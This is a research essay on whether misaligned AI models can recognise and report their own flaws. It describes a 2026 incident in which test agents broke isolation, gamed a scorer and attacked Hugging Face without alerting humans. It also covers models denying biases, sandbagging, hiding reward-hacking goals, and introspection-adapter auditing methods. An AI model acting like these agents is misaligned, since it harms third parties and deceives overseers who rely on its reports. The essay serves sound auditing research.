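In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents' reasoning shows a more ordinary motive than rebellion, although the events resemble a film about a machine uprising.

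Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They looked at 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. About 60% were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many agents in the incident had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

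The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. Some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

The percentages come from GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that read the transcripts, and the investigators did not have time to check its reading carefully. About 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model. The investigators worried that GPT-5.6 Sol might describe the agents' reasoning too charitably.

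These agents behaved more like students who discover that an exam is impossible and that the whole class is cheating than like the familiar fictional AI that wants power over people. An agent that described itself as a rebel machine would have been right that something was badly wrong but mistaken about its own goals.

It is unclear what the agents would have said if asked beforehand whether they would attack another company. The investigators could not question the main model involved, an unreleased internal OpenAI model, but it could easily have made a sincere prediction that it never would. The behaviour depended on an impossible task, a way to communicate with other agents, and many agents already taking part. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined it. A useful question would have had to describe those conditions, and probably no one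 would have thought of them.

Training can make misalignment depend on conditions that are even harder to guess. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, told Qureshi (2026) how the model his team had trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous seafood ones responded to questions about making money quickly. It suggested freelancing when the question named no industry, but stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry. Such a model's self-report could be accurate about every situation it covers and still miss the misalignment because it leaves out maritime situations.

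### A bias that no single answer reveals

Evans also described a bias in ordinary Claude models. When users asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, Claude gave a lower probability to those considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than to those considering Google or OpenAI. The probability should not depend on which company the user is considering.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that it had affected the estimate. The researchers checked the models' reasoning for signs that they had taken the question to be partly about the company named. They found that this could explain a slight bias against Google in Google's Gemini, but not Claude's bias. Some Claude models also favoured Anthropic in a question where the company appeared only as a tag on a tweet.

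Another experiment makes the effect easier to measure. A user asks for the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet. An estimate on one side of a threshold sends money to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side sends it to a bad one. The threshold is the median of the model's usual answers, so an unbiased model should land on the good side half the time. The share of biased answers is then:

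biased share = 2 × (share of answers on the good side − 0.5)

For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this measure was about 0.8, meaning about 90% of their answers fell on the side that helped the good cause. For GPT-5.6 it was 0.16. In one run where the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million, Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million and gradually lowered that to 36 million while insisting that it was being honest. Gemini and Qwen models often admitted that they were aiming for the good cause.

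A large set of estimates can prove that some denials of bias are false, even though no single estimate proves bias. Suppose 90 of 100 estimates land on the good side, so that 80 must be biased. If only 30 of the 90 came without a denial, at least 50 of the biased estimates came with one.

None of the three obstacles accounts for these denials. Claude has the concept of bias, treats bias as wrong and was in the situation where it occurred. But it lacks a comparison, because a model in one conversation never sees the forecast it would have given a user with a different investment. The giraffe case is less excusable, since the model's own reasoning contained all the downward revisions.

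Betley and colleagues suggest that a model may sincerely intend to be fair but be unable to tell by introspection that it is failing. Alternatively, training may have punished admissions of bias. They find sincerity less plausible in a test where models had to choose between two leisure activities at random. The models tended to pick the one they preferred and told the user the choice was random, even when their reasoning showed that it was not.

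This flaw has a familiar character too, the adviser who believes he is impartial while favouring his employer. He would deny being biased, so a model that matched itself to him perfectly would still give a false report. A developer can find the bias by changing the company's name and comparing many answers, without asking the model about itself.

### Misaligned without knowing it

The forum post *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* considers a more serious version of this ignorance. It calls an AI misaligned if the AI pursues goals fairly coherently across situations and behaves egregiously in some of them. Such an AI is unknowingly misaligned if it is less confident than its human overseers about its future egregious behaviour and the goals behind it.

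An AI might be honest and helpful until it meets an obvious chance to seize power. The post suggests that this could happen if developers filtered stories of AI takeover out of the training data, because the AI might not think of taking over until then. Tice and colleagues found that models trained without AI-related text chose fewer misaligned options. But if the post is right, such filtering could also leave a model unable to foresee its own misconduct. Other AIs might change after thinking hard about their values, or have a secret loyalty that only a password activates.

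According to the post, an AI could scheme for a long-term goal it only suspects it has. Even the possibility of such a goal gives it a reason to gain power now, because power is useful for most goals. It could also do harm without scheming, by cheating out of habit. It might not learn from its first offence that it is misaligned, because copies of a model may not share memories and cheating on a test may not seem like a sign of worse to come.

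An AI can be bad at examining its goals and still be good at hacking or persuasion, so having little self-knowledge does not make it too weak to be dangerous. Overseers might hope to catch such an AI easily, since it may be less careful to hide. The post partly accepts this, but points out that several ways of catching an AI fail if it is unaware of its misalignment. The AI has nothing to confess, a lie detector will not respond to a sincere denial, and the AI's reasoning may contain no trace of what it will later do.

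The post then estimates what share of misaligned AIs would be unknowingly misaligned. It gives a 25% chance that an AI cannot learn its values by introspection, a 30% chance that it cannot work them out by reflecting on its past or imagined behaviour, and a 60% chance that humans can discover the AI's goals through experiments while the AI cannot. Multiplying these gives 4.5%, which the post presents as a very quick guess.

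### Whether the three chances are independent

Multiplying the three figures is correct if they are independent, or if each later figure already assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The post does not state that the later figures assume this, and some of its remarks suggest that the conditions are linked. According to the post, AIs that do not know they are misaligned would probably be bad at introspection, reflection and testing themselves, so these failures would tend to occur together. The post also notes that if goals are hard to study in general, humans are less likely to discover them.

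The effect of such links is easy to calculate, using made-up strengths for each:

| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The three are independent | 25% × 30% × 60% | 4.5% |
| Poor introspection doubles the chance of poor reflection | 25% × 60% × 60% | 9% |
| The same, but humans are half as likely to do better than the AI | 25% × 60% × 30% | 4.5% |
| Poor introspection always brings poor reflection | 25% × 100% × 60% | 15% |

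The original figure could therefore be about right even if the three are strongly linked, because the effects of the links can cancel out. It could also be several times too low.

The third factor doesn't matter to anyone who relies on self-reports, because an AI that can neither introspect nor reflect will give a poor answer whether or not humans have discovered its goals some other way. The definition excludes cases in which the AI and its overseers are equally ignorant of its goals, which is when a true self-report would be most useful. Without the third factor, the estimate is 7.5% if the other two are independent and up to 25% if they are not. Both figures include some AIs that would discover their goals by experimenting on themselves.

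Even the higher figure leaves out most of the examples above, because overselling work and shading a forecast are not egregious in the post's sense, and a model that mislabels data on principle knows what it is doing. A reader of the post also suggested dropping the requirement that the AI be coherent across situations. One persona might know itself well but know nothing about another persona that could emerge in a long conversation. The author agreed that this made it more plausible that an AI could be misaligned without knowing it.

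### The growing stock of recognisable flaws

Self-reports may miss less misalignment than these examples suggest, because training seems to favour familiar characters. Evans told 80,000 Hours that an assistant that is malicious about code but ethical about everything else would have a "very weird personality" that pretraining text does not represent. Such strange, narrow flaws should therefore be less common than broad ones.

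Models are also trained on nonfiction, including researchers' extensive writing about reward hacking and AIs that scheme against their developers. Evans said that in Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, a model asked about its goals reasoned privately that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful. Few fictional villains have this goal, yet the model identified it correctly. The model's answer was false because it was dishonest, and a developer could have found the real goal by reading its reasoning.

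Every incident adds more such descriptions. Later models can learn from the public accounts of oversold work, false labels and the July attack. A future model that oversells its work may therefore have a name for the habit, though Opus 4.5 probably had none.

More descriptions of flaws help only when a model lacks the relevant concept. GPT-5.5 already had the concept of fraud, and Claude already had the concept of a conflict of interest. More descriptions also give a model more flaws to report falsely. And people can't describe a new kind of flaw until someone discovers it, so the first models to have it will be the least able to recognise it from their training data.

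## Training models to report what they have learned

Developers can give many models known flaws and train them to describe those flaws, rather than wait for models to pick up the names of flaws from published accounts. Ideally, this would teach models the general skill of describing whatever they have learned, instead of repeating what a fictional villain would say or the standard account of a helpful assistant. But the models might only learn a longer list of flaws to confess to.

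An early version of this training taught a very narrow skill. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 models, each with a hidden bias towards one topic. One, for example, brought up basketball whenever a user's message began with a certain code. The team trained an adapter on 4,660 of these models to make each one name its topic, then attached it to the other 100. For one small Qwen model, the answers scored 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.21 without the adapter.

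A second adapter learned to summarise the news stories a model had trained on. Each adapter was almost useless at the other's task, scoring about 1.2. The team also trained adapters to report the secret codes, but these failed on all 100 test models. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can find a hidden behaviour by partly activating it, but can find the trigger only by working backwards from whatever detects it.

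### How an introspection adapter works

Shenoy and colleagues extended this method in April 2026 with a larger model and a much wider range of behaviours. They call the result an introspection adapter, and they make it in four steps:

1. They fine-tune hundreds of copies of one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, so that each copy has a known behaviour. One copy acts like a dishonest car mechanic who plays down safety problems, another mentions tidal pools in any context, and a third adds errors when a user asks it to fix spelling.
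2. They write a first-person description of each behaviour and pair it with general questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics.
3. They train a single adapter across all the copies. They attach it to a few copies at a time and adjust it so that each copy becomes more likely to give its own correct description. The copies' own weights stay fixed.
4. They attach the adapter to copies they had held back and have another model score the descriptions. They then train the adapter to favour accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

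An auditor can then attach the adapter to a new model fine-tuned from the same original and ask it the same general questions.

The adapter could memorise which internal patterns go with which descriptions, so it needs to be tested on behaviours it was not trained on. With an adapter, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters correctly described new behaviours from the same broad categories 77.3% of the time, compared with less than 10% without one. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 37.7% with an adapter. Larger models were no better than smaller ones at describing themselves without an adapter, but they improved more with one.

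### Results on AuditBench

AuditBench is a harder test because its models learned their behaviours in different ways from those used to train the adapter, and had also learned not to confess. Its 14 behaviours include flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests, growing peppier over a conversation, and defending the dignity of inanimate objects, few of which resemble the behaviour of fictional AI villains.

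In a comparison by Shenoy and colleagues, the AI investigator identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time when it could use an introspection adapter as well as ordinary chat. It reached 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that examines a network's internal activity. The adapter's lead may be smaller than this, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% in a later version of the AuditBench paper for a tool that has the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format. However, that tool worked mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents.

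Those documents matter for the argument from stereotype matching because they gave some models a ready-made description of themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour and the other half on example conversations. With the introspection adapter, 50 of the 56 models gave a correct description at least once. Even if all 28 models trained on documents did so, at least 22 of the 28 trained on conversations did too.

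However, a model counted towards the 50 even if only one of its many answers was correct, and the grading was generous. One AuditBench model withholds information when users might harm animals. Under its instructions, the grader would accept "I will consistently reference animal welfare" from this model, because the topic is right. That answer would point an auditor to the right topic but give them the wrong idea of what the model does.

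AuditBench also shows that stereotypes can mislead investigators. In one condition, the investigator could read the results of Petri, an automated auditing tool whose standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. The investigator then often tested for things like self-preservation, which it almost never did otherwise. It identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. Petri's results did help it identify models that defer to mistaken users, in 41 runs, up from 17 with chat alone.

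An introspection adapter works less well on a flaw that the model already had before the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours, one of which was praising everything Anthropic's researchers showed the model. When they added the behaviours after training the adapter, the models reported them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the behaviours were already in the original model, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Without the adapter, neither model reported its behaviour. A flaw produced by a company's ordinary post-training would also be in the original model, so the lower rates are probably the better guide to how an adapter would perform on it.

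### Whether the information is already there

The adapter seems mostly to help the model report information it already has. Shenoy and colleagues replaced it with a single fixed vector, added at one layer of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the rate of correct reports rose to about 2.4 times the normal rate. The vector was the same for every copy of the model, so it couldn't contain the answer for any particular one. The copies' reports about their own behaviour therefore had to come mainly from their own weights.

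They also looked inside a model that had learned to add a warning about hazards and protective gear to every sentence. When someone asked this model about itself, words related to safety gear became active in its middle layers even without a small adapter, but faded before the output. With the adapter, these words lasted to the final layer and appeared in the answer. This is only one example, but it resembles the finding that Qwen's later layers suppress reports of injected thoughts.

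Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the adapter puts the model into an "introspection mode". This may be partly a change of persona, according to an informal analysis posted on a research forum. Its author took a steering vector for the role of a spy, made from prompts unrelated to hidden behaviours, and added it to some of the models Shenoy and colleagues had fine-tuned. On the sample tested, the spy vector matched the introspection adapter's detection rate, and a vector for a comedian did about as well.

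A spy persona gives a model no information about its own quirks, but it may weaken the standard self-description of an AI assistant and so allow other information into the model's answers. The scoring could also explain part of the result. One of the models had learned to structure every explanation as a circular journey. With the spy vector, it said that its explanations "circle back to the initial point", in an answer that itself ended where it began. A model can mention a habit like this just because it is carrying it out, and a quirk that showed less in the wording of an answer might go unreported.

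### The reward-model sycophant

The reward-model sycophant, the model organism that Cooney and colleagues questioned about its secret objectives, is the closest test of a novel goal. Anthropic released this version after four human teams had investigated an earlier one. It exploits 52 supposed errors in how reward models grade answers. For example, a reward model might give higher marks to any recipe that contains chocolate, so the sycophant adds chocolate whether or not it belongs. Each habit looks like a harmless quirk, and only the goal of exploiting these errors explains why the sycophant has all of them.

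Shenoy and colleagues asked the model 100 general questions about itself. It reported 2 of the 52 behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. One of the 16 was a behaviour the model had not been directly trained to show but had picked up by generalising from the others. But it never reported trying to get high scores from reward models.

An auditor would therefore have a list of odd habits with no obvious connection. If the auditor already suspected that the model was exploiting its graders, they could check the habits against that idea. Otherwise, they might remove the 16 habits one at a time and leave the goal and the other 36 habits in place.

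The omission more likely comes from the adapter's training than from a missing concept. Almost all of the adapter's training examples paired a model with a description of one behaviour, and none taught a model to name an aim that several behaviours served. The sycophant had read about characters with this very goal, because its training included invented documents about the graders' errors and AI systems that exploit them. Its training to conceal its objective may also have suppressed the goal more strongly than the individual habits. Researchers could separate these explanations by training an adapter on models whose many habits share a purpose, with the purpose as the correct answer.

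*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes another method, which got closer to the goal. It gives a model an "honest persona" that normally reviews the model's answers for problems. When the researchers activated this persona in an empty conversation with the sycophant and told it to talk about itself, it often admitted to having reward-model biases and listed specific ones, though they had never trained it to do this. They acknowledge that the persona relies partly on shortcuts learned from its training examples, which another model wrote. Still, the result suggests that the sycophant had information about what connected its habits, and that the introspection adapter failed to bring it out.

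### An adapter for each model

In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the introspection adapter on seven fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model. They asked each version 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers described the behaviour:

| What the model learned to do | Success with the introspection adapter |
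|---|---|
| Add French phrases when the prompt contains some French | 1.00 |
| Answer in the format of a computer terminal after a personal aside | 1.00 |
| Poison fish recipes, which led to other dangerous advice | 0.37 |
| Name former German cities, which led to German nationalism | 0.33 |
| Answer trivia questions falsely | 0.08 |
| Turn word-counting tasks into requests for cooperation | Almost 0 |
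| Reply entirely in French after a code word | 0.00 |

The adapter did better on the terminal format than on poisoned recipes, so resemblance to a villain doesn't explain these results. Having the right concept doesn't explain them either, since the adapter scored 1.00 on one of the two behaviours involving French and 0.00 on the other. The fine-tuning method also matters. When Kutsyk and Zieliński used an adapter with different settings to teach a model to add French phrases, the success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10.

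For the two behaviours at the bottom of the table, where the adapter failed, at least 99% of the answers confidently described a different behaviour that the model did not have.

Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative is to train a separate adapter for each model under investigation. They first record the model's internal activity just before it answers prompts from its own fine-tuning data, and again before it answers neutral prompts:

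behaviour direction = average activity on the fine-tuning prompts − average activity on the neutral prompts

They then train an adapter that keeps this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. Pushing in this direction alone can make the model perform the behaviour, for instance by answering in French when it should report that it speaks French. A second part of the training therefore favours describing a behaviour in plain English over performing it, and a third part keeps the answers fluent.

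On average, including a control model with no hidden behaviour, the new method succeeded on 66% of questions, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. Its reports included every hidden behaviour at least some of the time. False reports of other behaviours fell from 59% of answers to 29%. Independent raters also found fewer false reports with the new method, but by a smaller margin. In their ratings, the introspection adapter produced 1.3 to 1.7 times as many.

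### What the training data contribute

The new method requires the model's fine-tuning data, which an auditor could simply read, so its adapter is useful mainly when a model has learned something that the data do not make obvious. For example, the model trained on false trivia had begun to give false answers to other kinds of question. An automated judge classed 420 of its 500 self-reports as describing this broader tendency. It classed none of the reports produced with the introspection adapter that way. Independent raters agreed with only about 30% of the judge's "broad" labels, so the true number is probably much lower than 420, though still well above zero.

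But if a second model could predict this tendency from the trivia data, the adapter would have given the auditor little new information by Nisbett and Wilson's standard.

The reports depend on what the model has learned, not only on what the data contain. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved copies of a model at five points while it was learning to switch to French. The dataset was the same throughout, but adapters trained on the two earliest copies succeeded on at most 8% of questions. Once the model had mostly learned to switch, their success rate rose above 50%.

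This method resembles concept injection in that the researchers find the behaviour's direction and then make the model put it into words. It may therefore fail on a behaviour the network has no words for, such as the purchasing assistant's preference for names with an even number of letters. They also train the adapter on answers that begin with phrases like "One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I", which imply that there is something to report. The models often named the right behaviour but invented a trigger for it, such as a greeting in Spanish.

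So far, the method has worked only on models fine-tuned on written examples. Many real flaws, such as overselling unfinished work, probably come from reinforcement learning, where no example answers demonstrate the bad behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński hope to extend their method to such cases.

### Teaching models to admit mistakes

*Spilling the Beans* describes a simpler kind of training that involves no hidden behaviours. The researchers took 385 school-level questions and wrote two short conversations about each, one in which the assistant answers correctly and confirms that its answer was true, and one in which it answers wrongly and admits that its answer was false. After training on these 770 conversations, GPT-4.1 also admitted to hidden objectives that its instructions told it to keep secret, such as getting a student to reveal an email address. Without this training, it denied having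 such objectives every time.

Two further experiments in *Spilling the Beans* help explain why admitting factual errors has this effect. In the first, the model learned to admit false answers but not to give them itself, and it no longer revealed any details of its objectives. The second used hard questions on which the model held a firm but mistaken belief. Training it to give the factually correct verdict on its answers had little effect, but training it to give the verdict it believed, even though it was wrong, restored much of the effect.

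The training therefore seems to teach a model to say what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. That would correct lying, but not a model's honest mistakes about itself. If the legal and security models sincerely believed they were aligned when they said so, this training would give them no reason to change their answer.

The method also works only if the model can put its objective into words, which was easy when the objective was in its instructions. The researchers warn that a model might learn to pursue an objective from examples without being able to describe it. The method could still be useful combined with an adapter, if the adapter makes information available that the model then withholds.

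This training has the advantage of not giving the model any flaws to repeat. Its examples don't mention email addresses or secret goals, so when the model described such a goal, it could not have been repeating a confession it had been trained to give.

### A new stock of stereotypes

Introspection adapters supply such confessions, and there is good evidence that models repeat them. When Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to models with none of the behaviours in its training set, the models still tended to report those behaviours. The problem was especially bad in the original model, which had no planted behaviour. One common false report was that the model plays down medical emergencies, much like the mechanic who plays down car trouble.

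The adapter's two perfect scores in Kutsyk and Zieliński's test may also have been for behaviours it had been trained to describe. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed how Shenoy and colleagues had probably divided their data, and both behaviours fell in the part used to train the adapter, but they could not confirm this.

The clearest case involves sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The UK AI Security Institute had made two sandbagging models for an earlier exercise, in which ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to these models. The adapter's training set included models that answered certain questions correctly only when given a password. With the adapter, the Institute's models produced statements such as "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included". The adapter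 had apparently detected something like sandbagging, but the models described it using details from the adapter's training set. Similarly, a model that detects an unusual goal might describe it using details from science fiction.

Even the general claim of sandbagging was only weak evidence. The two sandbagging models made it in 33.0% of their answers, but AuditBench models that do not sandbag made it in 15.8% of theirs, so the claim is about twice as likely from a sandbagger as from another model. If one model in ten sandbags, hearing the claim once raises the probability from 10% to about 19%. Asking again would add less each time, because a model that makes a false claim once is likely to repeat it. Shenoy and colleagues also had no harmless models for comparison, and the adapter may have responded to some feature of the sandbaggers' training unrelated to sandbagging.

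The mixture of behaviours in the training set also affects how readily models confess to harm. Adding 100 models that played harmless roles, such as a careful medical expert, reduced correct reports from misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6% on average. Shenoy and colleagues think that so many harmless examples biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour. In the earlier odds calculation, the developer's choice of examples changes the starting odds of a confession, regardless of the model under investigation.

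Even so, trained reporters could not have described so many AuditBench behaviours, or so many new behaviours in the Qwen experiment, by only repeating their training examples. The adapter seems to make real information available, which the model then fits to the nearest description it has learned. More varied training might provide closer descriptions, but the benefit seems limited. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, increasing the number of behaviour categories from one to five raised correct reports on AuditBench from 1.9% to 10.0%, but adding two more brought no further gain.

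Auditors could reduce false reports by asking about each candidate behaviour separately. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter partly on yes-or-no questions about whether a model had a particular behaviour, and it answered such questions with over 90% accuracy. An auditor could collect open-ended reports, turn each into a yes-or-no question, and ask the same questions of models known not to have the behaviour. If those models also answered yes, the report would deserve little weight.

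The purchasing assistant's preference would still be hard to expose. The introspection adapter's training set includes models that follow a simple rule when choosing, such as always buying the cheapest home. With the adapter attached, the assistant might report that it always picks the cheapest supplier. An auditor could disprove this by checking its purchases, and might then look for another rule in how it chooses suppliers.
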